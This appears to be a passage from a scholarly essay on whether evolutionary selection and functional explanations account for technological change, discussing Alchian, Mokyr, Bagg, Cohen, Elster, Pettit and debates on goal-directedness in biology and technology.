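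According to the model, small families could not have spread if daughters had learned only from their mothers. Suppose that half of all women have five children and half have two, that half of the children are girls, and that every daughter has as many children as her mother did. There are then two and a half daughters from large families for each daughter from a small one, so the share of women with small families drops from 50 per cent to about 29 per cent in one generation. To keep the share at 50 per cent, 30 per cent of the daughters from large families would have to choose small ones, and no daughters from small families could choose large ones. Women must therefore have learned from their peers or from older women outside the family. They must also have preferred small families when hardly anyone around them had one, because copying the local average would have kept families large.

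None of the women needed to know this, and a historian who knew only their reasons might miss it. The model also helps distinguish two ways average family size could have fallen to the same level. It could have fallen gradually in every social class at once, from 5 to 4.8 to 4.5, or a new habit of having two children could have replaced the old one first among educated people and later among others. Sober reports evidence for the second pattern in at least some parts of Europe.

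But the model doesn't explain why educated Italian women came to prefer small families, or why poorer women followed them. Those are the questions historians most want to answer, so Sober expects such models to be of limited use to them. He adds that historians always make rough assumptions about how ideas spread and with what results, and that they have good reason to care about the mathematics only if those assumptions are wrong in a case that matters.

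The redundancy objection is therefore strong against explanations of why one variant is fitter, and much weaker against explanations of what its fitness leads to. The same is true in biology. Saying that the resistant RNA in Spiegelman's test tubes spread because it was fitter explains little until someone adds that a chemical was slowing down its rival. Ploughs, unlike the RNA, are chosen by farmers, who can usually say why they bought one and not another, though they may be mistaken.

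### Survival without foresight

Alchian's theory covers cases in which the participants can't explain the outcome, or explain it wrongly. Alchian (1950), in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, started from a difficulty in the textbook assumption that firms maximise profit. When the future is uncertain, every action has a range of possible results, and the ranges overlap. One plan may promise more on average but risk heavy losses, while another promises less and is safer. Managers have no rule for telling which plan will in fact earn the most. Afterwards, though, some firms have made profits and others losses, and those that go on making losses disappear. A firm that made a profit survives, whether its managers reasoned well, reasoned badly or were lucky. It doesn't have to do as well as it could have, only better than its actual competitors, just as the prize in a race goes to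 the relatively fastest, "even if all the competitors loaf", as Alchian put it.

He illustrated this with thousands of travellers who set out from Chicago on roads they pick at random. Only one road has petrol stations. Soon the only people still travelling are on that road, and an onlooker might take them for shrewd planners. If someone moves the petrol to another road, the travellers stranded on that road start moving again and the pattern of traffic changes, although nobody has changed course.

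In this example, the travellers' choices explain why each person is on a given road, but not why all the moving cars are on the same one. The location of the petrol explains that, and moving it would change which road has the moving cars. The example is an incomplete case of selection because it has sorting but no copying. It would be complete if newcomers chose roads where they saw cars still moving.

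Alchian called the example unreal, and he didn't believe that businesses were run at random. After showing what selection by the environment could do without foresight, he added imitation and trial and error back into his account. This weakens Penrose's complaint that Alchian left no room for motives. It also means that researchers have to find out, industry by industry, how much of a change came from firms that changed what they did and how much from firms that closed.

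Sober contrasts a learning hypothesis, in which managers understand the market and adjust to it, with a selection hypothesis, in which they carry on out of habit and the inefficient firms go bankrupt. Suppose that 40 of 100 haulage firms use vans and 60 use lorries. The price of fuel rises, and ten years later 80 per cent of the firms use vans. This could be because 40 lorry firms switched, leaving 80 van firms out of 100, or because none switched and 50 lorry firms closed, leaving 40 van firms out of 50. An economist could tell which happened by following individual firms. Alchian explicitly said his theory predicts that the set of firms will change its character even if no single firm does.

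"Selection" is not a redundant name for the managers' decisions, because a claim of selection can be false even when those decisions are described correctly. In the haulage case, if all the managers want to save fuel and all succeed in switching to vans, they produce the new pattern without any differential survival. The two histories would also call for different policies. A loan to buy vans would help firms in the first history, where managers already want to switch, but might do little in the second, where they stick to lorries out of habit.

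### Blind variation in engineering

Alchian's travellers choose without any knowledge, which engineers rarely do. The psychologist Donald Campbell had a less extreme idea, that knowledge grows through "blind variation and selective retention". In his sense, a trial is blind to the extent that the person making it can't know beforehand whether it will succeed. It need not be random or thoughtless. An engineer can have excellent reasons for a design and still be partly blind, because those reasons don't guarantee that it will work.

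Walter Vincenti, an aeronautical engineer who became a historian of technology, applied this to aircraft. In the early 1930s, wheels that fold away in flight were one of several options for a fast aeroplane, though they now look like the obvious choice. They reduced drag but added weight and complicated machinery, so designers had sensible arguments for and against them. The designer John Northrop did well for a time with fixed wheels inside streamlined covers. As aircraft became faster, the saving in drag mattered more, and retractable wheels became standard. The designers' reasons explain why a particular firm tried them, but to explain why they became standard we also need the later rise in speeds, which the designers could only guess at.

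How blind a trial is depends on what tests are available. An engineer with a wind tunnel can discard many bad shapes before anyone builds them, and more accurate tests leave fewer bad designs to fail in the market or in battle. The redundancy objection should therefore grow stronger as engineering science improves, at least for features that engineers know how to test.

Joel Mokyr (2016), in *Science, Technology, and Knowledge*, applies Campbell's idea to economic history. He treats techniques, which he defines as sets of instructions for manipulating nature, as the things that evolve. Apprentices learn them from masters, rivals imitate them, and people alter them as they go. There are always more techniques than anyone can use, so some must lose out. Mokyr borrows Samuel Butler's joke that a chicken is an egg's way of making another egg, and suggests that a technique likewise uses people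 to make another technique. Yet he gives people the decisive role, since firms, households and authorities consciously select which techniques to use.

That raises the question of whether evolutionary models are redundant. Mokyr calls it a "reasonable criticism" that they offer little direct insight that standard economic models can't provide. He says most of their results can also be derived from standard models if economists specify them properly. He also says the criteria that determine which techniques win are historically contingent, an answer he finds somewhat unsatisfactory. Nineteenth-century Americans, for example, put price and efficiency first, while the French preferred individually made goods where they could get them. In that comparison, national taste seems to provide nearly all of the explanation.

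Selection still makes a modest contribution to the explanation. Economists who find two producers making the same thing in very different ways tend to suspect that one of them is making a mistake. Someone thinking in terms of selection will also ask whether the variety is a source of later improvement. More importantly, Mokyr points out that selection favours what works best now over what could become better, even when every choice is rational given what people know at the time. Suppose that one kind of plough scores 20 today and can never be raised above 25, while another scores 15 but could reach 40 after years of small changes. Smiths who copy the better plough each year will end up with the first kind. Each smith's reason explains his own choice, but nobody chose 25 over 40. Even someone who knew every smith's reasons would still have to work out their combined effect over time to see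 where they led.

### Two claims that people run together

Much of the quarrel comes from treating a claim about the world as if it settled a question of method. In *When will a Darwinian approach be useful for the study of society?*, Bagg (2017) argues that Darwinian principles quite likely apply to human culture at some level of abstraction, but that it doesn't follow that social scientists should change what they do. Nettle (2017), in *Hanging On To The Edges*, makes much the same distinction, and notes that after some forty years the journals of sociology, politics and history are not full of calculations of cultural fitness. Their absence fits Bagg's argument, although academic habit could also explain it.

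Bagg assumes for the sake of argument that every social practice worth studying is an adaptation, then asks what a social scientist would gain by knowing this. The assumption is useful in biology. A biologist puzzled by an animal's trait can ask whether it helps the animal find food, avoid predators or attract mates. There are few such hypotheses, and the biologist can compare each with the possibility that the trait drifted to its present frequency by chance.

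People join social groups for a nearly endless list of reasons. Bagg mentions people who emigrate to the United States, young Muslims who left France to join Islamic State, and gay teenagers who move from small conservative towns to big cities. In each case a group gains members, so some of its practices presumably attract them. But economic opportunity, hostility to Western capitalism and freedom from traditional norms pull people in contradictory directions, and the theory doesn't indicate which of them matters in which case. Experiments could help to decide, but researchers can't randomly assign people to religions.

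His remaining argument is that people have watched their own practices develop and have usually thought of the plausible explanations already, whereas biologists study creatures whose lives they don't share. For example, when a machine makes the same goods from fewer materials, investors put money into the companies that use it, other companies buy it, and it spreads because it makes firms more efficient. The machine is an adaptation, but everyone involved already knows why it spread. Theories of imitation often add little either. People may copy those with prestige, but someone still has to find out why a given practice is prestigious, which was the historian's original question.

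Bagg gives selection a larger role in explaining how firms organise themselves. A routine that raises profits can spread through expansion, spin-off companies and imitation, even when no one has identified what makes it work. He credits Alchian with showing that economists shouldn't infer from a firm's efficiency that its executives are clever. Even here, he thinks the theory only directs attention away from the executives, and researchers still have to discover which routines helped.

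He then gives two lessons that are hard to reconcile with his claim that little would change. A practice can spread without benefiting society, the people who adopt it, or anyone else. And if a harmful practice spreads because it gives its users an advantage, persuading some of them to abandon it will not stop it, since someone else will eventually take it up. Stopping it requires changing the conditions that make it advantageous. He regards these lessons as separate from the question of why people do what they do. But on Woodward's account of explanation they are hardly separate, because someone who knows that changing the conditions would alter the outcome, and that persuading one user would not, knows a good deal about why the practice exists.

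### Wheels, bows and cars

Bagg's argument from familiarity depends on a fact about people, that they generally understand why their practices succeed. For tools, researchers can test this.

Derex, Bonnefon and colleagues (2019), in *Causal understanding is not necessary for the improvement of culturally evolving technology*, had chains of participants try to make a wheel roll faster down a sloping rail by sliding four weights along its spokes. What one person had done was passed to the next. According to the CNRS, the French national research organisation, the wheel's speed depends on how its mass is distributed around the axis and on the position of its centre of mass. A rolling wheel uses some of its energy to spin, and it uses less if the weights are close to the middle. A balanced wheel with all its mass at the rim speeds up only half as fast as one with all its mass at the axis. A wheel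 whose centre of mass starts higher also gets a stronger initial push.

These two factors conflict. A weight can raise the centre of mass only if it sits away from the axis, where it also makes the wheel harder to spin. So people who understand only one factor will be misled if they design the wheel around it alone.

To measure understanding separately from success, the researchers showed participants ten pairs of wheels and asked them to predict how each pair would perform. The wheels differed in the distribution of mass in five pairs and in the centre of mass in the other five. Speed rose over the generations and understanding did not, as the researchers had predicted when they registered the study in advance. In another version of the experiment, participants could also pass on their theories of how the wheel worked, but this made no noticeable difference to the pace of improvement. Derex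 and colleagues explain that people mostly came up with simple theories about whichever factor had caught their attention, and those who inherited such a theory explored fewer arrangements.

The participants aimed for a faster wheel and got one, but they lacked an explanation of why one arrangement beat another. It is true that they chose the fast wheels, but that doesn't explain how people with poor theories arrived at good wheels. To explain that, we need to describe how people tried arrangements, measured them and built on what had worked. The CNRS concluded that archaeologists should be careful about inferring ancient people's mental abilities from their tools.

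In *Technical reasoning is important for cumulative technological culture* (2021), François Osiurak and colleagues disputed the finding. They repeated part of the experiment and found that understanding did increase as the wheel improved. The disagreement matters to the redundancy objection because the more people understand, the more of the improvement their reasoning can explain. But a rise in both doesn't show whether participants built better wheels because they understood more or learned from handling better wheels. Giving some people a good wheel and others a good explanation, then comparing their progress, would help answer this.

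A laboratory wheel is new to everyone who uses it, but a traditional tool may have generations of expertise behind it. Jacob Harris, Robert Boyd and Brian Wood therefore tested what Hadza men, hunter-gatherers in Tanzania who make their own bows, know about how bows work. In *The role of causal knowledge in the evolution of traditional technology* (2021), they found that the men understood some of the mechanical relationships but not others. Blind copying therefore doesn't explain the bow, but its makers also couldn't have derived the whole design from what they know.

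Modern industry is a harder case for selection, because professional engineers design every product and managers decide which to keep. In *Competition and extinction explain the evolution of diversity in American automobiles* (2016), Erik Gjesfjeld and colleagues applied a statistical method that palaeontologists use on fossils to the first and last appearances of American car and truck models made between 1896 and 2014. The rates at which models appeared and disappeared both fell about fourfold over the period. In its last thirty years, more models disappeared than appeared. Competition among models explained these changes better than oil prices or economic growth did.

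No manager set the rate at which models appeared across the industry, so the study identifies a pattern that nobody could find in one company's minutes. It is weaker evidence for selection in the strict sense, because the dates when models were introduced and discontinued don't show which earlier car a later one was based on, or whether any feature of a car caused it to last. A manager might also explain the finding in ordinary terms, by saying that the company launched fewer cars because the market was crowded. But the study shows that crowding mattered more than the alternatives, which the manager could not have known from the experience of one firm.

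### Where selection adds most

As a working rule, selection adds most to an explanation when the result differs from what any chooser understood or aimed at. It adds almost nothing for Bagg's efficient machine, because buyers wanted lower costs and knew the machine would reduce them. It adds more for the experimental wheel, if the original finding holds up, because the result went beyond what the participants understood, even though they were aiming for speed. It also adds more for the smiths who end up with a plough that can't be improved past 25, because none of them intended that outcome, though they may understand each plough perfectly.

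The rule applies to particular features of a technology and to particular contrasts. Buyers' stated wishes may fully explain why phones became thin. But they may not explain why one internal layout displaced the others among thin phones, if buyers never saw the layouts and engineers couldn't predict which would be cheapest to repair. A writer who says that "phones evolved by selection" hasn't specified which of these facts needs explaining.

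Ignorance among the choosers is a reason to look for selection, but it doesn't prove that selection is at work, because other processes can also produce results that no one planned. Alchian himself warned of this with an example he took from the mathematician Émile Borel. Two million Parisians pair off and toss coins once a second for eight hours a day. Each pair stops as soon as the winner of the first toss is no longer ahead. After ten years, about a hundred pairs would still be playing, and if the players left the game to their heirs, a dozen or so pairs would remain after a thousand years. The number falls so slowly because it is inversely proportional to the square root of the time, so a game that lasts a hundred times as long leaves about a tenth as many pairs.

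The pairs that last have no quality that the others lacked. A historian who saw only the survivors might well look for what made them last, and would probably believe they had found it. The same could happen with a company that has traded for a century, or a design that has outlasted its rivals. Alchian advised drawing no conclusion until we know how many began, and how large, risky and frequent their gambles were.

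## When does a technology's usefulness explain why it exists?

A car horn warns pedestrians and annoys people who live near busy junctions, but only the warning helps to explain why cars have horns. Philosophers call an explanation functional if it accounts for a thing's existence or persistence by one of its useful effects. Such explanations are easy to offer for technology, because nearly everything people build is useful to somebody. Alchian's coin-tossers showed how readily an onlooker credits survivors with a quality they don't have. Even when a technology is useful, it may have survived for some other reason.

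### Wright's test and Millikan's history

In his 1973 article "Functions", the philosopher Larry Wright proposed that the function of X is Z if X is there because it does Z, and Z is a result of X's being there. A car horn's warning meets both conditions. The annoyance it causes meets only the second, since annoying people is not why cars have horns.

Wright's first condition excludes lucky accidents. In one of his examples, a small nut works loose in an engine and lands under a screw, where it corrects a badly adjusted valve. The nut is now useful, but that isn't why it is there. The second condition excludes cases like oxygen's combining with haemoglobin, which is how oxygen gets into the blood, not a result of its being there. Oxygen's function in the blood is to help release energy. Godfrey-Smith (1993), in *Functions*, judged that much of the work in the twenty years after Wright proposed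 his idea refined it, although several of the philosophers who did that work resisted the description.

The philosopher Christopher Boorse found a case that Wright's conditions wrongly admit. A scientist notices a break in a hose carrying chlorine, but the gas knocks him out before he can mend it. The break is still there because it releases gas, and the gas escapes because the break is there. Yet it would be odd to say that the break's function is to gas scientists.

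Ruth Millikan defined functions by a history of copying. On her account, a plough has the function of cutting clay if it is a copy of earlier ploughs, shares the features that let them cut clay, and exists partly because they did so. The break in the hose has no function because it isn't a copy of earlier breaks. A plough that has rusted through keeps its function because its history hasn't changed, and using a telephone as a doorstop doesn't give it a new function. Unlike Andrew Woodfield, who looked for the exact conditions under which people can apply sentences containing "in order to", Millikan was not trying to capture how people use the word "function".

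Her definition requires much the same evidence as a claim of selection, namely that smiths copied the earlier ploughs because those ploughs cut clay well.

### Tools have makers

A newly invented tool's use can explain why it exists, even though the tool has no ancestors of its own kind. If a smith makes the first curved blade because he expects it to turn clay, his intention connects the blade's use with its existence, whether or not anyone ever copies it. Millikan also allows a new device to take its function from its maker's purpose. *Functional Analysis and Etiology* treats artefacts as a special case for the same reason. Without a designer's intention, something else has to connect what a thing does with its existence, and natural selection is the obvious candidate.

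Strictly speaking, the smith's belief that the blade would be useful explains why it exists. Inventors have built perpetual-motion machines because of similar beliefs, and those machines don't work. The blade's actual usefulness is part of the explanation only if it helped produce the smith's belief, perhaps in a trial on wet ground, or if it led people to keep or copy the blade afterwards.

Such support is harder to find for claims about larger beneficiaries. Someone may write that motorways spread because the economy needed them, or that cheap cameras spread because they serve the state. Particular ministers may have wanted these results, in which case their plans provide the explanation, as the smith's did. But if the writer means that the benefit to the economy was enough without anyone aiming at it, we still need to know how that benefit led people to build motorways.

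### Cohen on explaining first and finding the mechanism later

The most careful debate about such claims concerns Marx's theory of history, which gives technology the main role. G. A. Cohen defended a version of the theory in *Karl Marx's Theory of History* (1978). Jon Elster, who was also sympathetic to Marx, objected to how Cohen defended it. Elster's "Marxism, functionalism, and game theory" appeared with a reply in *Theory and Society*, volume 11, issue 4 (1982). Roemer later collected essays by both men in *Analytical Marxism* (1986).

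Cohen's productive forces are the tools, machines, materials and premises that people produce with, together with workers' strength, skill and technical knowledge. Relations of production are people's powers over labour and the means of production. A slave controls neither his labour nor his tools, a serf controls some of each, and a wage worker controls all of his labour but none of the tools. Cohen claims that a society has its particular relations of production because they are suited to developing its technology further from the level it has reached. He is therefore explaining ownership by its usefulness for the growth of technology.

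Cohen adopted this reading because Marx seemed to hold two conflicting views. Marx thought that the state of technology explains who owns what, but also that ownership largely controls how technology develops. Cohen saw no other way to reconcile them than to say that ownership takes a certain form because of the effect that form would have on technology.

Cohen claims that shoe factories grew large because shoemaking was already the kind of industry in which growth would save money. That was true before the factories grew, so he is not explaining the past by the future, as he would be if he said they grew because of the savings that came later.

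Cohen also argues that we can know that a benefit explains something before we know how. A child can know that a match lit because someone struck it, without knowing anything about friction or oxygen. Someone who knows no genetics but sees insects regularly develop resistance to new pesticides can reasonably conclude that they develop it because it protects them. And if factories grow when growth would cut costs, and not otherwise, he thinks it plausible that they grow because of the savings, even if nobody knows whether managers planned the growth or competition produced it.

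Cohen doesn't think that showing a thing's benefit is enough to explain why it exists. He imagines ten communities without a religion, each about to fall apart for lack of one. A prophet visits all ten, but only one accepts his teaching, and the other nine perish. The surviving community needed a religion, but it has one because its members liked the prophet's looks.

Elster replied that Cohen's method needs many cases, which Marx's theory doesn't have. To support a general law that ownership changes whenever a change would help technology, a historian would need many changes to compare, but capitalism seems to have arisen as a system only once. It is also hard to say when capitalist ownership first became the best arrangement for technology, or when it will stop being so. Cohen admitted that nobody had explained well how the benefit to technology brings about the change in ownership, and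 he called his own answers "not very satisfactory".

The method is more likely to work for factories. Suppose an economist studies 40 industries. Larger factories would cut costs in 20 of them, and average factory size grows in 18 of those 20. It grows in only 3 of the other 20. This is fair evidence that the savings help explain the growth.

But nobody assigned the savings at random, so a third factor may have caused both the savings and the growth. Elster takes an example from the historian Paul Veyne's work on the ancient world, where severe inequality both led the poor to resign themselves to their position and made their resignation useful to their rulers. Resignation therefore appeared where it was useful, although its usefulness did not produce it. Similarly, the 20 industries in which size cut costs may have been those that used big steam engines. If the engines needed large halls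 and many workers, factories would have grown even if growth had saved nothing. The economist could check by looking for a country that taxed large factories heavily enough to cancel the savings. If factories with steam engines kept growing there, the savings probably did not cause the growth.

### Elster's five conditions

Elster set out a stricter standard in *Explaining Technical Change* (1983). A pattern of behaviour X is explained by its effect Y on a group Z only if:

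1. Y is an effect of X.
2. Y is good for Z.
3. The people who produce X do not intend Y.
4. The members of Z do not recognise Y, or at least do not recognise that X causes it.
5. Y keeps X going through a causal feedback loop that passes through Z.

Cohen's factory example shows how the list works. He imagines owners who enlarge their factories for reasons other than cost, such as prestige or reducing tension between managers. Suppose there are 100 shoe firms with 10 workers each, and 30 owners expand to 100 workers because a big building impresses people. Their costs fall from 10 shillings a pair to 8, they cut their prices, and the market price settles at 9. The small firms now lose a shilling on every pair, and 60 of the 70 close over the next few years.

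To meet the first condition, a historian has to show that size, rather than better leather or newer machines bought by the same owners, reduced the costs. To meet the second, she has to name the group that gained. The large firms gained but the shoemakers who lost their work did not, so it would be careless to write that large factories spread because they were good for "the industry". Owners' letters may show that they were thinking of prestige, which would meet the third condition, and that they credited their later profits to hard work or a good location, which would meet the fourth. The fifth is met because the savings allowed lower prices, which kept the large firms open while small ones closed.

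The savings explain only part of the change. The average firm first grew from 10 workers to 37 because the 30 owners expanded out of vanity. The average then rose to 77.5 as small firms closed, and this second rise was due to the savings. If a tax had taken 2 shillings per pair from large factories, the first rise could still have happened, but we wouldn't expect the second.

Suppose instead that the owners expanded because their accountants had predicted the savings. The third and fourth conditions fail, and Elster would call the explanation intentional, not functional. Cohen would still call it functional, with a purpose as its mechanism. They would agree about what happened in the shoe trade, so this part of their disagreement is about classification. But the two mechanisms do differ. A false report that large factories waste money would stop owners who were building to save money, but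 owners who wanted an impressive building might ignore the report and drive their small rivals out anyway.

Most loose talk about what technology does for "the system" fails the fifth condition. Elster found many Marxist explanations that only pointed to a benefit. He borrowed a distinction from the sociologist Georg Simmel between a ruler who sets others fighting in order to control them and a bystander who merely gains from their fight. For example, a police force may benefit from a gang war it did nothing to start. Locksmiths likewise sell more locks when burglars get better tools, but that is no reason to think that locksmiths, or the needs of the lock trade, caused burglars to get those tools.

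Elster also complained that people can nearly always find a benefit if they can choose when to look for it. A new machine may provoke a strike and cost the owner money this year, break the union and raise profits within five years, and bring in a hostile government within twenty. Anyone who wants to call the machine good for owners can stop counting at year five. Researchers can avoid this by naming the group that is supposed to benefit, and the period, before they look at the results.

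By 1986 Elster had withdrawn part of his demand. He now thought Cohen's position was hard to fault in principle, and that researchers could improve a functional explanation without tracing the whole feedback loop. His example was a society in which talented people from the lower class can rise. Their rise makes the society prosperous, prosperity creates openings and makes the regime seem legitimate, and legitimacy leads people to seek advancement instead of revolution. The openings and ambition then produce more upward movement. Someone who knew only that people rise whenever their rising would bring prosperity could strengthen the explanation by discovering that prosperity creates openings and legitimacy, even without learning that legitimacy encourages ambition. Elster still thought researchers should look for the whole loop in practice. That seems right for the history of technology, where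 there are few cases and the records are often good enough to follow particular firms.

### Four ways to close the loop

At least four mechanisms could connect the savings with the spread of large shoe factories. They can produce the same rise in average factory size, but they leave different records.

| Mechanism | How the savings spread large factories | What a historian should find |
|---|---|---|
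| Intention | Owners foresee the savings and build large | Cost estimates older than the buildings, and cancelled plans where the estimates were bad |
| Imitation of success | Owners copy firms that they see doing well | Visits, borrowed plans and expansions that follow a neighbour's good years |
| Elimination | Firms that stay small lose money and close | Surviving firms that have hardly changed size, and many closures among the small |
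| Reinforcement | An owner repeats whatever came before a good year | Growth in steps, each after a rise in the firm's own profits, and retreat after losses |

Imitators often reveal that they are imitating by copying useless features along with useful ones. Suppose the most profitable factory in a district owes its profits to its size but also has a clock tower. If a dozen new factories copy both the size and the tower, their owners probably did not work out what made the first one profitable. They knew that it made money but not why, so the case can still meet Elster's fourth condition. Owners who understood the savings from size would have copied the size and left out the tower, unless they wanted a tower for some other reason.

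Cohen describes a further possibility, which he calls Lamarckian after the biologist Jean-Baptiste Lamarck. He compares it to an animal's teeth becoming sharper because it chews food that requires sharp teeth. Similarly, a workshop that keeps receiving large orders may knock through a wall one year and add a row of benches the next. It can grow into a factory without anyone deciding to build one or comparing profits from year to year, and without any rival failing. Cohen also expects these processes to combine. Firms may at first drift towards a larger size under competition, then grow deliberately once managers notice the benefits.

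All of these mechanisms take time, and Elster doubted that societies usually stay the same long enough for them to work. Evolution can fit an animal to its surroundings because the surroundings often change slowly compared with the animal. If small shoe firms take ten years to fail, and changes in fashion or transport alter the best size every five, the surviving firms will be suited to a market that no longer exists. This objection applies much less to intention, since an owner who sees a change coming can plan for it. Anyone who relies on elimination should therefore be able to say how fast firms failed and how long the same size remained the best.

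### Why machines save labour

Elster's chapter in Roemer's collection discusses a kind of technology whose usefulness to a whole class of people may not explain why it exists. Inventions have tended to save labour when wages rise relative to the cost of capital. On the Marxist account he criticises, this happens because labour-saving inventions benefit capitalists as a class by reducing the demand for workers and so pushing wages back down.

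Employers as a group may benefit, but the account as it stands doesn't show how that benefit causes the machines to exist. "Capital" is shorthand for many separate employers, and one firm among thousands can't noticeably lower the general wage by choosing a particular machine. Employers do sometimes organise, but Elster knew of nobody who had suggested that they met to decide which kinds of machine to invent.

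The economist W. E. G. Salter showed that rising wages give a firm no special reason to search for inventions that save labour. When wages rise, a firm has a reason to replace workers with machines of kinds that already exist. Once it has done that, it would welcome any new technique that cuts its costs, because a pound saved on machinery is worth as much as a pound saved on wages.

The economist William Fellner tried to defend this explanation by supposing that firms expect wages to keep rising. Elster objected that each firm should then do the opposite of the rest. If other firms adopt labour-saving machines, demand for workers falls, wages stop rising, and a firm that steered its research towards saving labour has wasted money. If the others don't adopt them, wages keep rising and the firm should have steered its research that way. But if all firms are equally rational and know it, none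 has reason to expect the others to choose differently from itself. Elster concluded that rational choice alone could not explain what firms did.

He mentioned other causes that might. Paul David, an economic historian, proposed that inventors improve techniques in no particular direction, but that improvements come faster among techniques that already use a lot of machinery. High wages lead firms to adopt those techniques, so the firms are already using them when the improvements arrive. Another possibility is that managers pay most attention to whatever has recently become expensive.

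If David is right, labour-saving machines would have appeared even if they had not changed the general wage. Employers as a class would have gained from the machines without planning them, as Simmel's bystander gains from a fight between others. A government that wanted a different kind of invention would do better to support research into techniques that use more labour, rather than look for employers who planned the present ones.

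### Benefits in reserve

All the cases so far concern benefits that have already had an effect. Philip Pettit, in "Functional Explanation and Virtual Selection" (1996), argued that a benefit that has not yet had any effect may still explain why a practice would survive if something threatened it. Pettit (2000), in *Rational choice, functional selection and empty black boxes*, calls this explaining the resilience of a pattern, as distinct from why it emerged or what has sustained it. Similarly, stabilisers that hang just above the ground explain why a child's bicycle wouldn't fall over if she wobbled, even though they play no part in keeping it upright while she rides well.

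Suppose a supermarket chain has barcode scanners in 40 branches because a supplier once installed them for free. They save a lot of time in the 20 busy branches and almost none in the 20 quiet ones, but no manager has ever compared the two. The time saved therefore explains neither how the scanners got there nor why they are still there. Then a power surge destroys all of them, and each branch must pay for any replacements out of its own budget. If the busy branches buy new scanners as soon as queues build up, while the quiet ones go back to typing in prices, that is good evidence that the time saved made the scanners resilient in the busy branches. It already made them resilient before the surge, when nobody was thinking about the time they saved.

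Elster's list would exclude this case, since no feedback had taken place before the surge. But Pettit is answering a different question from Elster's, and it is often the one people care about when they say that a technology is "here to stay" or that the economy "needs" it. They may not know or mind how container ships came into use. They mean that if some disaster sank half the fleet, shipping firms would rebuild it because of what the ships save them. That claim doesn't require the economy to have wishes, since the firms would be acting for their own reasons.

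A technology can be useful without anybody being willing to defend it. Thousands of people may each use a drinking fountain twice a year. If the council removes it, perhaps none of them will care enough to write a letter, and the fountain won't come back. A benefit makes a technology resilient only if somebody would notice the loss, want the technology back enough to act, and have the power to restore it. A writer who can't identify such a person has no grounds for claiming that the technology would survive.

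Researchers can test such claims where accidents, strikes, bans or shortages have interrupted a technology's use in some places but not others. If its benefit explains its use, the technology should return where the benefit was large and not where it was small, as in the two kinds of branch. Its return alone is not enough evidence, because habit, a contract or an order from head office might also bring it back. For stronger evidence, a chain could remove the benefit directly by opening so many tills in some of the busy branches that nobody had to queue, and then see whether those managers still paid for scanners.

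The answer also depends on the threat. Scanners that would survive a power surge might not survive a heavy tax, and neither test would show what managers would do if shoppers began scanning groceries with their phones.

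## Can technology as a whole have goals, like an organism?

Supermarket managers replace broken scanners because they want shorter queues, so the managers' goal explains why the technology comes back after a disturbance. People who compare technology as a whole to an organism make the further claim that the entire system has aims of its own. The claim doesn't require technology to be conscious. Biologists say that a salmon swims upriver in order to reach the stream where it hatched, and they can test this without knowing what, if anything, a salmon feels. The claim about technology should be tested in the same way.

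### Blood, thermostats and rivers

The philosopher Ernest Nagel tried to define goal-directedness by behaviour alone. *Goal Attributions in Biology* (Okasha, 2022) describes the two properties he thought essential, plasticity and persistence. Plasticity is the ability to reach the same end from different starting points, and persistence is the ability to get back on course after a disturbance by making internal adjustments. Nagel's example was the water in human blood, which the body keeps at about 90 per cent. The kidneys pass more water after a long drink and less after heavy sweating.

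A thermostat set to 20 degrees behaves in much the same way. It brings a house to 20 degrees from 5 or from 15, and if someone opens a window, it runs the boiler for longer. But a river seems to pass the test too. Rain that falls almost anywhere in its basin can end up in the sea, and if a landslide blocks the valley, the water rises until it spills over and flows on. Nagel worried about a similar case, a marble that settles at the bottom of a bowl wherever one lets it go. He added another condition to exclude it, but Okasha finds that condition somewhat obscure. In Okasha's view, no purely behavioural account has ruled out such cases.

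Behaviour also leaves it unclear which end state is the goal. The river reaches both the sea and the lowest ground, and its course gives us no reason to call one the goal rather than the other. A salmon whose home stream has dried up never reaches it, so we can't identify the salmon's goal from where it ends up.

Unlike the river, the thermostat has a setting, a sensor that measures the temperature, and a switch that starts the boiler when the temperature falls below the setting. Okasha suggests that goal-directed processes may share something like this, an inner state that represents the goal and helps to produce the behaviour. He is unsure whether this covers every case that biologists care about, such as a tadpole's growth into a frog. But an experimenter can test for such a state. If someone turns the dial down to 17, the house settles at 17, although neither the house nor the weather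 has changed. If someone holds a candle under the sensor, the boiler stays off while the house gets colder. An engineer cannot redirect a river in either of these ways and has to change the ground it runs over instead.

The biologist Daniel McShea instead looks for the source of direction outside the system. In *Upper-directed systems*, McShea (2012) argues that food-seeking organisms, thermostats, torpedoes and evolution all consist of something that moves within a larger structure. A homing torpedo can correct its course from almost anywhere because the sound of the target ship surrounds it. In *Operationalizing Goal Directedness*, Lee and McShea (2020) treat goal-directedness as a matter of degree, with at least two partly independent components, so on their approach even the marble can count as slightly goal-directed.

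That is a consistent way to use the word, but it makes the claim about technology much less interesting, since technology might have a goal only in the sense that a marble does. It is also unclear what larger structure could direct technology as a whole. A phone design changes within a market that rewards some designs and not others, but Kelly's technium already includes markets, so little except the physical world is left outside it to direct it.

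Suppose a war destroys a third of a country's power stations, and five years later the country generates as much electricity as before. This looks like persistence, and we can find plenty of settings and sensors. Ministers have targets for capacity, grid operators watch their instruments, and householders complain about blackouts. If the ministers halve their targets and the country builds half as many stations, the target was theirs. Anyone who credits the recovery to technology as a whole needs to find another setting that would still bring the power stations back after all these people had changed their minds.

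### Aims as a way of predicting

The philosopher Daniel Dennett would say that this search for inner machinery is unnecessary. We take what he calls the "intentional stance" towards a thing when we treat it as having beliefs and desires and predict that it will act rationally on them. Someone playing chess against a computer does this when she assumes that it "wants" to win and expects it to take her undefended queen, without looking at its program. Dennett doubts that there is a sharp line between really having aims and behaving as if one had them, and he judges the stance by whether it helps.

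Describing something as having goals clearly does help explain it sometimes. Gardner (2019), an evolutionary biologist, argues that people easily solve logical problems about agents with goals but fail at the same problems in other forms, and that biologists who think of organisms as agents notice patterns they would otherwise miss. Worker honeybees, for example, eat eggs that other workers have laid, and it is natural to say that they want the colony to rear the queen's offspring instead. This is shorthand for why the behaviour evolved, since, as Okasha points out, a bee's nervous system is too simple for it to be literally true. The shorthand is harmless as long as nobody mistakes it for an account of what happens inside the bee.

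The stance can also mislead. According to Okasha, experiments have shown that *Portia* spiders follow a simple rule about horizontal lines in their field of vision when they take long detours around obstacles to reach their prey. The spiders look as if they are planning, because they seem to survey the ground before setting off and take detours even when this means losing sight of the prey. An observer who assumed they were planning would have had no reason to think that the lines mattered.

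If we describe something as if it had goals, that description has to predict better than a plainer one. "The river wants to reach the sea" predicts worse than "water runs downhill", because the Okavango runs downhill into the Kalahari and never reaches the sea.

### Where the parts share a purpose

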